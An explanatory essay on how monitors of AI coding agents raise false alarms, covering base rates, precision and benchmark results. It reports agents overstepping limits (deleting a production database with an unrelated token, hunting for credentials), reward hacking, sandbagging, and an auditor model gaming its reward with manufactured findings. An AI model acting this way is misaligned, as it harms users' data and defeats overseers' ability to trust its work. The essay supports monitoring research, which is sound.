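# False alarms in monitors of AI coding agents and the review work they create

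## What a monitor of a coding agent does and how its mistakes are counted

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that works on software by reading and editing files, running commands and calling other tools. Its commands can do damage, so companies and developers now run a second automated system, called a monitor, that judges the agent's actions and blocks or reports those that look harmful or unauthorised. Most monitors are also language models. They miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones, creating alerts that a person or the agent itself then has to deal with.

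A session begins when a developer types a request, such as fixing a failing test. The agent then enters a loop. *TrajMark* (2026), a paper on tracing who owns session records, describes the loop in four steps. The agent observes the state of the repository (the project's files and their history), asks a language model what to do next, runs a tool, and records the action and its result. Many actions only retrieve information, such as listing directories, searching for a name, or opening part of a file. Others edit code or run tests, and the last one submits the work. A monitor reads some or all of the transcript, which is the full record of instructions, tool calls, outputs and, where available, the model's written reasoning.

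Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples of why people monitor coding agents, adapted from the company's own incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on a project, some on the developer's machine and some on a shared server. The agent listed the ones on the server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task.

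A token of that kind led to data loss in April 2026 at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), an agent in the code editor Cursor ran into mismatched credentials while working in a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the live service). It found a token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the production database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the founder explains that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete anything else.

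Anthropic lists four possible causes of a dangerous action: overeagerness to finish the task, an honest mistake about what the action will affect, instructions an attacker has planted in something the agent reads (prompt injection), and a model pursuing its own goal. Overeagerness is hard to detect because the action looks like ordinary problem-solving. Whether the branch deletion was harmful depends on what the user wanted, which the transcript may not show.

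The older safeguard is to ask the user each time. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems request approval while the agent runs, and noted that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. They found no product that left the judgement to a language model alone. That finding is already out of date, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), because in August new sessions on several of its plans began running by default in auto mode, where a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

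### When the monitor looks, and what it can do

Some monitors check an action before it runs. Auto mode is one, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes another, for Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, a bounded area where it may read, write and run commands freely. To act outside the sandbox, for instance to reach a website or edit a file elsewhere, it needs approval from a separate reviewer model. The reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the exact action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Simpler checks use fixed rules to block actions before they run. For example, GitHub puts its Copilot agent behind a firewall that blocks requests to internet addresses outside an approved list.

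Other monitors read the session while the agent is working or after it has finished. OpenAI monitors the reasoning and actions of its Astra models this way, and its *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that a harmful action may already have completed by the time the monitor raises a concern. Stopping the conversation does not reverse the action. Anthropic also runs monitors offline, on stored transcripts of its own staff's agents. A late check cannot be relied on to prevent harm, but it adds no delay to the agent's work and, unlike a check on a single pending command, can consider what the agent did next.

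An alert can lead to three kinds of response, and the price of a false alarm differs a good deal between them.

- **Deny one action.** The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another way. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which the reviewer denied seven actions. The agent found a safer route after four of them and stopped to ask the user after three. A wrong denial may therefore cost a retry and no human time at all.
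- **Stop the session.** This protects against an agent that keeps trying, but a mistake throws away a task in progress. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface cannot resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped.
- **Notify a person.** The agent may carry on undisturbed, and the whole cost of a false alarm falls on whoever reads the alert.

One monitor can do all of these. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built for its test environments after Claude models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

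### Four outcomes and four rates

Each verdict can turn out in one of four ways. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful and 950 are harmless. The share of harmful actions, called the base rate, is 5% in this example. That is much higher than one would expect in ordinary use, and is used only to keep the numbers round.

| | Monitor flags the action | Monitor lets it through | Total |
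|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | 40 true positives (catches) | 10 false negatives (misses) | 50 |
| **Harmless action** | 38 false positives (false alarms) | 912 true negatives | 950 |
| **Total** | 78 alerts | 922 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags: 38 ÷ 950, or 4%.
- The **false-negative rate** is the share of harmful actions that it lets through: 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.
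- **Recall** is the share of harmful actions that it flags: 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. It always equals one minus the false-negative rate.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are correct: 40 ÷ 78, or about 51%.

Many monitors produce a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the 50 harmful actions but also flags more of the 950 harmless ones, so both recall and the false-positive rate rise.

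Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is the figure a reviewer experiences and the one most easily left out of a laboratory test. *Parallax* (2026) tested a guard for agents' actions on 50 legitimate actions from normal development work. The guard blocked 18 of them in its strictest configuration, a false-positive rate of 36%, and none in its default configuration. Because all 50 actions were legitimate, every block was bound to be a false alarm, so the test cannot show what the guard's precision would be in real use, which also depends on the base rate of harmful actions.

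All four rates also depend on someone deciding which actions were harmful. OpenAI tells developers that a flag means the agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. Reviewers can also make mistakes. When Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flaws in its model training environments, it found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives. Those flags were on training environments, not agents' actions, but the same error when reviewing agents' actions would make a monitor's precision look worse than it is. Misses are even harder to count because an action that raises no alert normally gets no review.

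### Two ways to misread a false-positive rate

Some writers and vendors use "false-positive rate" for the share of alerts that are wrong, which is one minus precision. This usage is easy to find in work on static analysis, which scans code for likely defects without running it. For example, *Total Recall, Language Processing, and Software Engineering* (2018) attributes developers' failure to act on most warnings to the "high false positive rate of the reported warnings", where the denominator is the number of warnings. In the worked example, this usage would give a rate of 49%, while the standard definition gives 4%.

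Counts of warnings alone are not enough to calculate a false-positive rate. In *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (2021), researchers checked 375 warnings from a tool named Better Code Hub by hand and judged 109 of them correct, a precision of 29%, so 71% of the warnings were wrong. The tool's false-positive rate in the standard sense could be almost anything, because it also depends on how much sound code the tool did not flag. A team that mistakes a 4% false-positive rate for the share of alerts that are wrong will plan its staffing for about three false alarms among the 78 alerts in the table, when there will be 38.

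Readers can also mistake the unit of a rate, which may be every action, the actions that the monitor checked, or whole sessions. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer denied 7 of the remaining 720, which is about 1% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, because the snapshot does not separate wrong denials from right ones.

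Counting false alarms per session instead of per action changes the rate much more. If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless action with probability *p*, and a harmless session contains *n* checked actions, the chance of at least one false alarm in that session is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming errors are independent. With *p* at one in a thousand, the chance is 9.5% for 100 checked actions and 39% for 500. Real errors are probably not independent, since a monitor that misjudges a command once is likely to misjudge it again in the same session. This clustering would leave more sessions without a false alarm, but a tiny per-action rate can still produce a noticeable per-session rate. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a customer of Claude Code, about 10% of sessions include a denial. That figure again includes both correct and mistaken denials, and it is not comparable to a per-action rate.

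Recall can also look better than it is because of how catches are counted. On one hard test set, Trębacz and colleagues report a recall of 96.1%, counting a dangerous session as caught if the reviewer would have rejected at least one of its actions. One catch is enough if a flag ends the session, but if the monitor only blocks the flagged action, the agent continues and its other harmful actions may get through. Anthropic replayed a security test in which an internal research model had broken into outside systems, and found that auto mode would have blocked 7% of the model's actions. This would count as a catch under the any-action standard, but Anthropic concluded that the blocks might not have reliably prevented harm.

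### Who receives the alerts

"Maintainers" here means everyone who has to deal with alerts: developers who run agents, people who maintain the code that the agents change, and staff who tune the monitor. In a small project, one person may do all three jobs.

Developers see fewer alerts than the monitor produces, because many denials go only to the agent. In Codex, OpenAI interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The developer can also approve a single retry of a denied action, but the retry goes back through the reviewer, which may deny it again. Monitors that stop a conversation reach the developer more directly. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that a user whose session has paused can open the findings, compare them with what the agent was supposed to do, and in some cases let the session continue. An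 application built on the programming interface receives an error code instead, and its developers have to arrange for someone to look into it.

Code maintainers see alerts in the pull request, the proposed change they review before merging. When the firewall blocks a request from Copilot, GitHub adds a warning there with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The person reading the warning may not have given the agent its task, and has to judge whether the request was suspicious or the address is harmless but missing from the approved list.

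The third group is responsible for changing that list. At GitHub's customers, this group consists of repository administrators and the owners of the organisation's account. Companies that use Codex can write their own policy for the reviewer model, and workspace owners can have alerts from the whole organisation sent to one place. The vendors also have such staff. Trębacz and colleagues track how often users override a denial and which commands the reviewer flags most. At Anthropic, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a second automated stage filters out the offline monitors' false positives and passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers, who read them by hand. Because other people started these sessions, the researchers often have to work out from the transcript alone what the user wanted.

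## Why most alerts are false when misbehaviour is rare

In the example of 1,000 actions, 5% were harmful and about half of the alerts were correct. If misbehaviour were rarer, the same monitor would have lower precision, even though it would be just as good at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. There would be fewer harmful actions to catch, but about as many harmless ones that could cause false alarms.

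### Calculating precision

Precision depends on three rates. Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*, and suppose a monitor judges *N* whole sessions. Of these, *bN* are harmful, and the monitor flags a share *r* of them, which gives *rbN* catches. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* sessions are harmless, and the monitor flags a share *f* of those, which gives *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false alarms. Precision is catches divided by all alerts, and *N* cancels:

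precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *rb* is the share of all sessions that are harmful and flagged, and *f*(1 − *b*) is the share that are harmless and flagged. The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of an alert given misbehaviour into the probability of misbehaviour given an alert.

At a base rate of 2%, 200 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, and a monitor with 80% recall catches 160 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless sessions, so 160 of its 650 alerts are correct. The table repeats the calculation for a lower base rate and a lower false-positive rate.

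| Base rate | False-positive rate | Catches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 160 | 490 | about 25% |
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 98 | about 62% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 8 | about 500 | about 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8 | about 100 | about 7% |

Between the first row and the third, catches fall from 160 to 8, but the number of false alarms barely changes. Almost all sessions are harmless in both cases, so the number of false alarms depends on the number of sessions and on *f*, and very little on how common misbehaviour is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same calculation for single actions, where a 1% false-positive rate produces an expected 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

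Higher recall raises precision only slightly here. If the monitor in the first row caught every harmful session, its precision would rise from 25% to 29%. Cutting its false-positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise precision to 62%.

### How low the false-positive rate has to be

Precision is 50% when catches and false alarms are equal, that is, when *rb* = *f*(1 − *b*). Solving for the false-positive rate gives:

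*f* = *rb* / (1 − *b*)

With 80% recall (*r*) and a 2% base rate (*b*), the false-positive rate *f* must be about 1.6% for half of all alerts to be correct. At a 0.1% base rate, it must be about 0.08%. The tolerable rate is *rb*/(1 − *b*), and it falls almost in proportion to the base rate because the denominator only changes from 0.98 to 0.999. When misbehaviour is rare, *f* is therefore roughly *rb*. A team that wants 90% precision needs nine correct alerts for every false one, so it must divide these figures by nine, which gives about 0.18% at the 2% base rate.

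Rates this low are also hard to demonstrate. At a rate of 0.08%, a tester would expect one false alarm in 1,250 harmless sessions, so seeing none in a small test is weak evidence that the rate is that low. The *Parallax* guard's default configuration blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, but a guard that wrongly blocks nearly 6% of legitimate actions would still have a one-in-twenty chance of blocking none in a test of that size.

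*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports the same problem with a larger test. One of its text classifiers flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. That result shows only that the classifier's false-positive rate is probably no higher than about 0.4%, so its precision at a 2% attack rate could be anywhere from 77% to 100%. By the same formula, the lower end would be about 15% at an attack rate of 0.1%.

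### Axelsson and the base-rate fallacy

Stefan Axelsson brought this argument into computer security with *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which applied it to software that scans a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy alone, ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick would test positive, but so would 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

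Axelsson imagined intrusion detection at a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%.

Suppose the detector catches both of the day's intrusions. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are real. With a rate of one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

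The longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with the few published tests of real detectors. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the required rate. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was an assumption and called for measurements. He also recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to find, instead of with the number of harmless events, and this advice applies directly to agents.

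Later evidence from security operations, a field related to agent monitoring, fits the argument. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. As a share of alerts, this figure corresponds to precision, not to the base rate of attacks among all events.

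### From a test set to real sessions

Tests of agent monitors usually contain far more misbehaviour than real use does. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 94% on a test set that is half harmful, but only 25% at a 2% base rate.

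They then ran their own detectors and recalculated precision for rarer attacks. One was a simple statistical model based on which tools an agent calls and how it behaves. Given one hijacked and one harmless session, it scores the hijacked one higher 88% of the time, which would usually be considered good. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack caught. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision was 0.4%.

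Some monitors' alarms are often false even before this correction. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that 39% to 58% of alarms were false in four combinations of benchmark and monitor. That share would be higher in ordinary use if the monitors kept the same error rates, because harm is presumably rarer there than in a benchmark.

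The base rate to use in the formula depends on what counts as misbehaviour. The 2% in the worked example is realistic for some serious kinds. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring or review in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset and in none of 3,671 sessions at Zhang's organisation, Transluce. *Wink* (2026) used a much broader definition and put the prevalence of misbehaviour at about 29% in 42,920 real coding-agent sessions. At that base rate, the example monitor's precision would be 87%. A team can therefore make precision look much better by counting alerts on minor lapses as correct, even if it deployed the monitor to find rare, serious misbehaviour.

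Counting alerts is a poor way to estimate the base rate. At a true rate of 0.1%, the example monitor flags about 5.1% of sessions, so a team that treated every alert as real misbehaviour would overestimate the rate by a factor of about fifty. If the team knew the monitor's error rates, it could correct for them using *b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), where *q* is the share of sessions flagged. But when misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can greatly distort the result. A team that believed the false-positive rate was 4.9% when it was really 5% would get a base rate of 0.23%, more than double the true one.

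The value of *f* is also an average over the harmless work the monitor sees, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the monitor. The statistical model that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions included in the benchmark as difficult cases. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. With the same monitor and the same rate of misbehaviour, a company whose developers often handle credentials or delete cloud resources could see many more false alarms than one whose developers mostly edit web pages.

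### How errors add up within a session

If a monitor judges individual actions, its false-positive rate per session must be calculated from its rate per action. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code and reported a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Auto mode's classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project, but a long task could still include 200 harmless actions that it does check. If errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%.

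The precision formula gives misleading results if a false-alarm rate per action is used for whole sessions. Suppose 2% of 10,000 sessions are harmful, the monitor catches 80% of these, and any flag sends the whole session to a person. Using a per-action rate of 0.4% as *f* would predict 39 false alarms and a precision of 80%. But if each harmless session contains 200 checked actions, 55% of harmless sessions would be flagged. That would produce about 5,400 false alarms and a precision of about 3%. Auto mode avoids this review load because most of its denials go only to the agent.

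A monitor's errors within a session are often correlated, because the actions share a project, a user's instructions and a set of tools. If the monitor wrongly denies an action, the agent may also try a similar one, which the monitor misjudges for the same reason.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this clustering in simulated workplaces where one AI agent pressed another to reveal a secret, such as an access token. The monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Its threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless calls to the model. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If the flags were independent, about 69% of those episodes would contain at least one. In fact, 59% did, because flags tended to fall in the same episodes.

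At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless checked actions produces 0.8 false alarms on average, whether or not the errors cluster. If the false alarms all fell in one session in ten, those sessions would average eight each and the others would have none, which would be easier on most developers but much harder on a few.

Whether false denials cluster also matters for rules that stop a session after repeated denials. Anthropic's auto mode stops and alerts the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If errors were independent, three false denials in a row would occur in roughly one such session in 80,000. If harmless sessions reach that limit with any regularity, clustering is almost certainly the cause.

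### Whether a monitor with low precision is useless

A monitor can be worth running even if most of its alerts are false, because it can make harmful sessions much easier to find. In the first row of the table, 25% of flagged sessions are harmful (the monitor's precision), about 12 times the 2% rate among all sessions. Someone who reads the 650 flagged sessions finds 160 harmful ones, but could expect to find only 13 in 650 sessions picked at random. Among the sessions that the monitor did not flag, about 0.4% are harmful.

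At a 0.1% base rate and the same 5% false-positive rate, precision is only 1.6%, but flagged sessions are 16 times as likely to be harmful as the average session. A reviewer has to read about 63 flagged sessions to find a harmful one, compared with 1,000 sessions picked at random. When misbehaviour is rare, the improvement over random review is close to *r* ÷ *f*, here 80% ÷ 5% = 16, and hardly depends on the base rate. Whether a team can justify reading 63 sessions per catch depends on the staff available and how much harm a catch prevents.

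A monitor is useless if it flags harmful and harmless sessions equally often. Abbasi and colleagues trained a statistical model on one benchmark and tested it on another, where it flagged 22.5% of hijacked sessions and 22.4% of harmless ones. Alerts like these carry no information at any base rate. On the benchmark it was trained on, the same model was useful despite its precision of 7.6%. In 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacked, it would flag 203 and catch about 15 of the hijacked ones, while a random sample of 203 would contain about four.

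When precision is low, a company cannot treat every alert as proven misbehaviour. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that in network security, responding to every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set when to respond, so that a company need not act on every signal. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, reach a similar view of monitors that look for agents' unnoticed failures rather than misbehaviour. They recommend using these monitors to rank runs for human review. At 25% precision, a company's reviewers would read four flagged sessions for each harmful one they found. If the company instead ended every flagged session automatically, it would interrupt three harmless tasks for each harmful one it stopped.

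## How accurately current monitors tell bad sessions from good ones

The worked examples assumed a monitor with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 5%. Researchers estimate these rates by running monitors on transcripts that people have labelled as good or bad. In tests on agents' transcripts, the best language models catch between about 80% and nearly all of the misbehaviour while flagging 5% of the harmless transcripts. The assumed figures are therefore reasonable for a laboratory test, but the same monitors would probably do worse on everyday coding sessions.

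### From a score to an error rate

In a typical test, the monitor reads each labelled transcript and scores it, for example from 0 to 10 for how strongly the agent appears to have cheated. The researchers then plot recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The resulting line is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1 and one that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC is also the monitor's average recall across all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant in practice, because nobody would run a monitor that flags, for example, 60% of harmless sessions. Rates below 1% matter most when misbehaviour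 is rare, but they make up only a hundredth of the range.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can still raise more false alarms before it catches a bad session. A monitor that ranks 90% of bad transcripts above every good one and scores the other 10% no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.95. One that gives its highest scores to 1% of the good transcripts and ranks every bad transcript just below them has an AUROC of 0.99. In 10,000 sessions of which ten are bad, the first monitor can catch nine with no false alarms, while the second raises about 100 false alarms before it catches any.

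Recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate is more informative, provided the test contains enough harmless transcripts to measure such a rate.

### What monitors catch at a 5% false-positive rate

In October 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on 403 software and research tasks. METR had begun using language models to detect misbehaviour in its own evaluations but had no labelled data to check their results against. It concentrated on reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking is exploiting a task or its scoring in an unintended way, such as changing the grading program instead of solving the problem. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability.

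METR found its examples of reward hacking in existing transcripts by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using some automated classification. A person reviewed every case, which left 103. The same search turned up no severe sandbagging, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage the task without being caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, and METR had a second model edit out the mentions, for example by changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". This gave 1,505 transcripts.

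For comparison, people checked 1,014 harmless transcripts. METR left another 8,229 out of its monitor tests. These were presumed harmless, but an estimated 6% were mislabelled.

The monitors were general-purpose language models with a short prompt. Each read the transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk, and gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it. They saw the agent's written reasoning where available. GPT-5 performed best, with an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because it estimated that its researchers could handle about that rate of false alarms during an evaluation.

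Some of the missed sessions were plainly bad. An agent asked to make a program run faster instead altered the clock that the scoring program used, so that elapsed time appeared a thousand times shorter, and described the trick in a code comment. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0, and its output described the agent's changes as valid improvements that did not tamper with any timers. Lowering the threshold cannot catch a case like this, because a threshold of 0 would flag every session.

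METR also found that its monitors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10. Adjusting the threshold therefore has little effect, and lowering it from 8 to 3, for example, would flag few additional transcripts. If 2% of harmless transcripts score 10, any threshold that still flags transcripts will have a false-positive rate of at least 2%.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They stayed close to METR's original prompt to keep the results comparable. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected a different prompt would have solved this. A company that switches its monitor to a newer model could run into the same problem.

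At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every monitor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming-contest problem. o3 found that it shared a software library with the grader, edited the scoring function to pass every submission, and described the plan in its reasoning. The monitors missed some trickier cases.

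OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news site's account of the study, reports results of about 98% for reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. It credits GPT-5 with the 98%. If that is right, newer models do not explain the improvement over METR's 87%, because GPT-5 was METR's best monitor too. A difference in the sample might explain it, since METR released only the 7,179 transcripts on tasks that were already public. These include at most 103 examples of reward hacking, so each one changes recall by about a percentage point or more.

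Recall on sandbagging barely changed in a year. METR had warned that some sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript, since deliberately poor work can look exactly like the work of a weaker model. A better monitor model would not catch such cases if the transcript does not contain the evidence. METR recommended comparing an agent's performance across many tasks instead.

Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested are unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Those estimates still have to correct for the monitor's error rates, because a raw count of alerts greatly overstates misbehaviour when it is rare.

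### Long agent sessions and unfamiliar data

MALT covers one organisation's tasks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined reward-hacking data from eleven public datasets and tested six inexpensive language models on 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets. Some transcripts were single answers to short tasks. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain agents' sessions with many steps and tool calls. Each model gave a probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100, and a transcript was flagged at 50 or above.

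| Monitor | AUROC, all transcripts | AUROC, MALT and TRACE only | False-positive rate, all transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.902 | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.878 | 3.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.791 | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.847 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.871 | 35.3% |

The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had an AUROC of 0.960 and a false-positive rate of 9.4%, but its provider withdrew it before the researchers could test it on MALT.

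At the same threshold, the four models at the top of the table had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE, which contain agents' sessions, than on the other datasets. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless transcripts correctly let through, fell by roughly half as much, so the monitors mostly missed more hacking and did not raise many more false alarms. A team that sees the usual number of alerts could therefore fail to notice that its monitor has become much less sensitive.

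GPT-5 Nano's results show how much can depend on the threshold. It gave high scores to harmless transcripts as well as bad ones, so a threshold of 50 flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. Although it ranked last overall, on agents' sessions alone it was slightly more accurate than any other model in the table, at 83.0% compared with 82.5% for Gemini.

Pooling datasets can also distort AUROC. If one dataset has blatant hacking and another has plainly honest work, a monitor can get a high pooled AUROC by separating the two, even if it cannot tell good sessions from bad within either dataset. Quan and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC for each dataset and averaged the results. Averaging lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.962 to 0.943 and raised GPT-5 Nano's from 0.817 to 0.857. The rise suggests that GPT-5 Nano's scores were higher in some datasets than in others, in which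 case no single threshold would suit them all.

Accuracy also depended on the type of hacking. The four stronger models correctly classified 98% to 100% of transcripts involving reward tampering, where the agent rewrites the code that checks its work. For environment exploitation, such as changing a timeout so that a failing test passes, they were right only 54% to 72% of the time. There were at most 43 of these examples, so the figures are rough.

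MALT and TRACE differ from the other datasets in their tasks, tool formats, mix of behaviours and labelling, as well as in session length, so the weaker results may not be due to length alone. The test was also too easy in one respect, because Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). All 153 excluded transcripts came from MALT, more than a quarter of the 572 they had selected from it.

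*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on session length. It uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided on its own, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor read each session up to the objection and had to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. Across eight models, the monitor cited a correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Averaged over three of the models, this rate was 67% for the shortest third of sessions and 42% for the longest third, where the median length was about 86,000 tokens.

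Sun and colleagues raised these numbers without training the models. Their software grouped each user request with the agent's actions and responses, then linked related groups, instead of giving the monitor a plain chronological log. The eight models then cited correct evidence in 37% to 61% of sessions, and the same three models gained about 11 percentage points on the longest sessions.

Other changes to what a monitor reads have less predictable effects. METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning, a small Qwen model's AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while the larger Qwen 3.5 Flash's fell from 0.977 to 0.950 on a subset of 800 transcripts.

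Training a monitor does not reliably make it more accurate on unfamiliar data. Quan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895 but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on one dataset. When the training data included examples from every dataset in the test, the AUROC was 0.997. A vendor who tests a monitor on the kind of data it was trained on could therefore honestly report a nearly perfect result that is a poor guide to how the monitor would perform on a customer's sessions.

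### Why monitors need harmless cases

Sun and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 sessions that all contained a decision worth checking, and they told it so in the prompt. The test therefore cannot measure false alarms, which they examined separately. Finding the most questionable decision in a session is also easier than judging whether any decision is questionable enough to interrupt someone.

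Another part of their benchmark gives some indication of how often monitors report problems that aren't there. The researchers deleted several requirements from a software project's documentation, then asked the monitor to read the code and list what was missing. It could list any number of omissions, including none. The best model scored 0.49 out of 1 on F1 when it worked directly from the project's files. F1 falls both when a monitor misses real omissions and when it lists wrong ones.

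In work at Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that harmless cases matter in training too. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* describes how they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models by questioning them. This task differs from reading a coding agent's transcript, but both require judging whether there is anything to report. The models under investigation had instructions that gave them a hidden behaviour, and the auditor earned a reward for its investigation.

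Rosu and Wang first trained an auditor to find problems using two simple rewards. One depended on how concerning the investigation's results appeared, and the other on a yes-or-no judgement about a target model with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to hack both rewards, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established, which led to false alarms. Under the first reward, it often pressed the target model for a confession.

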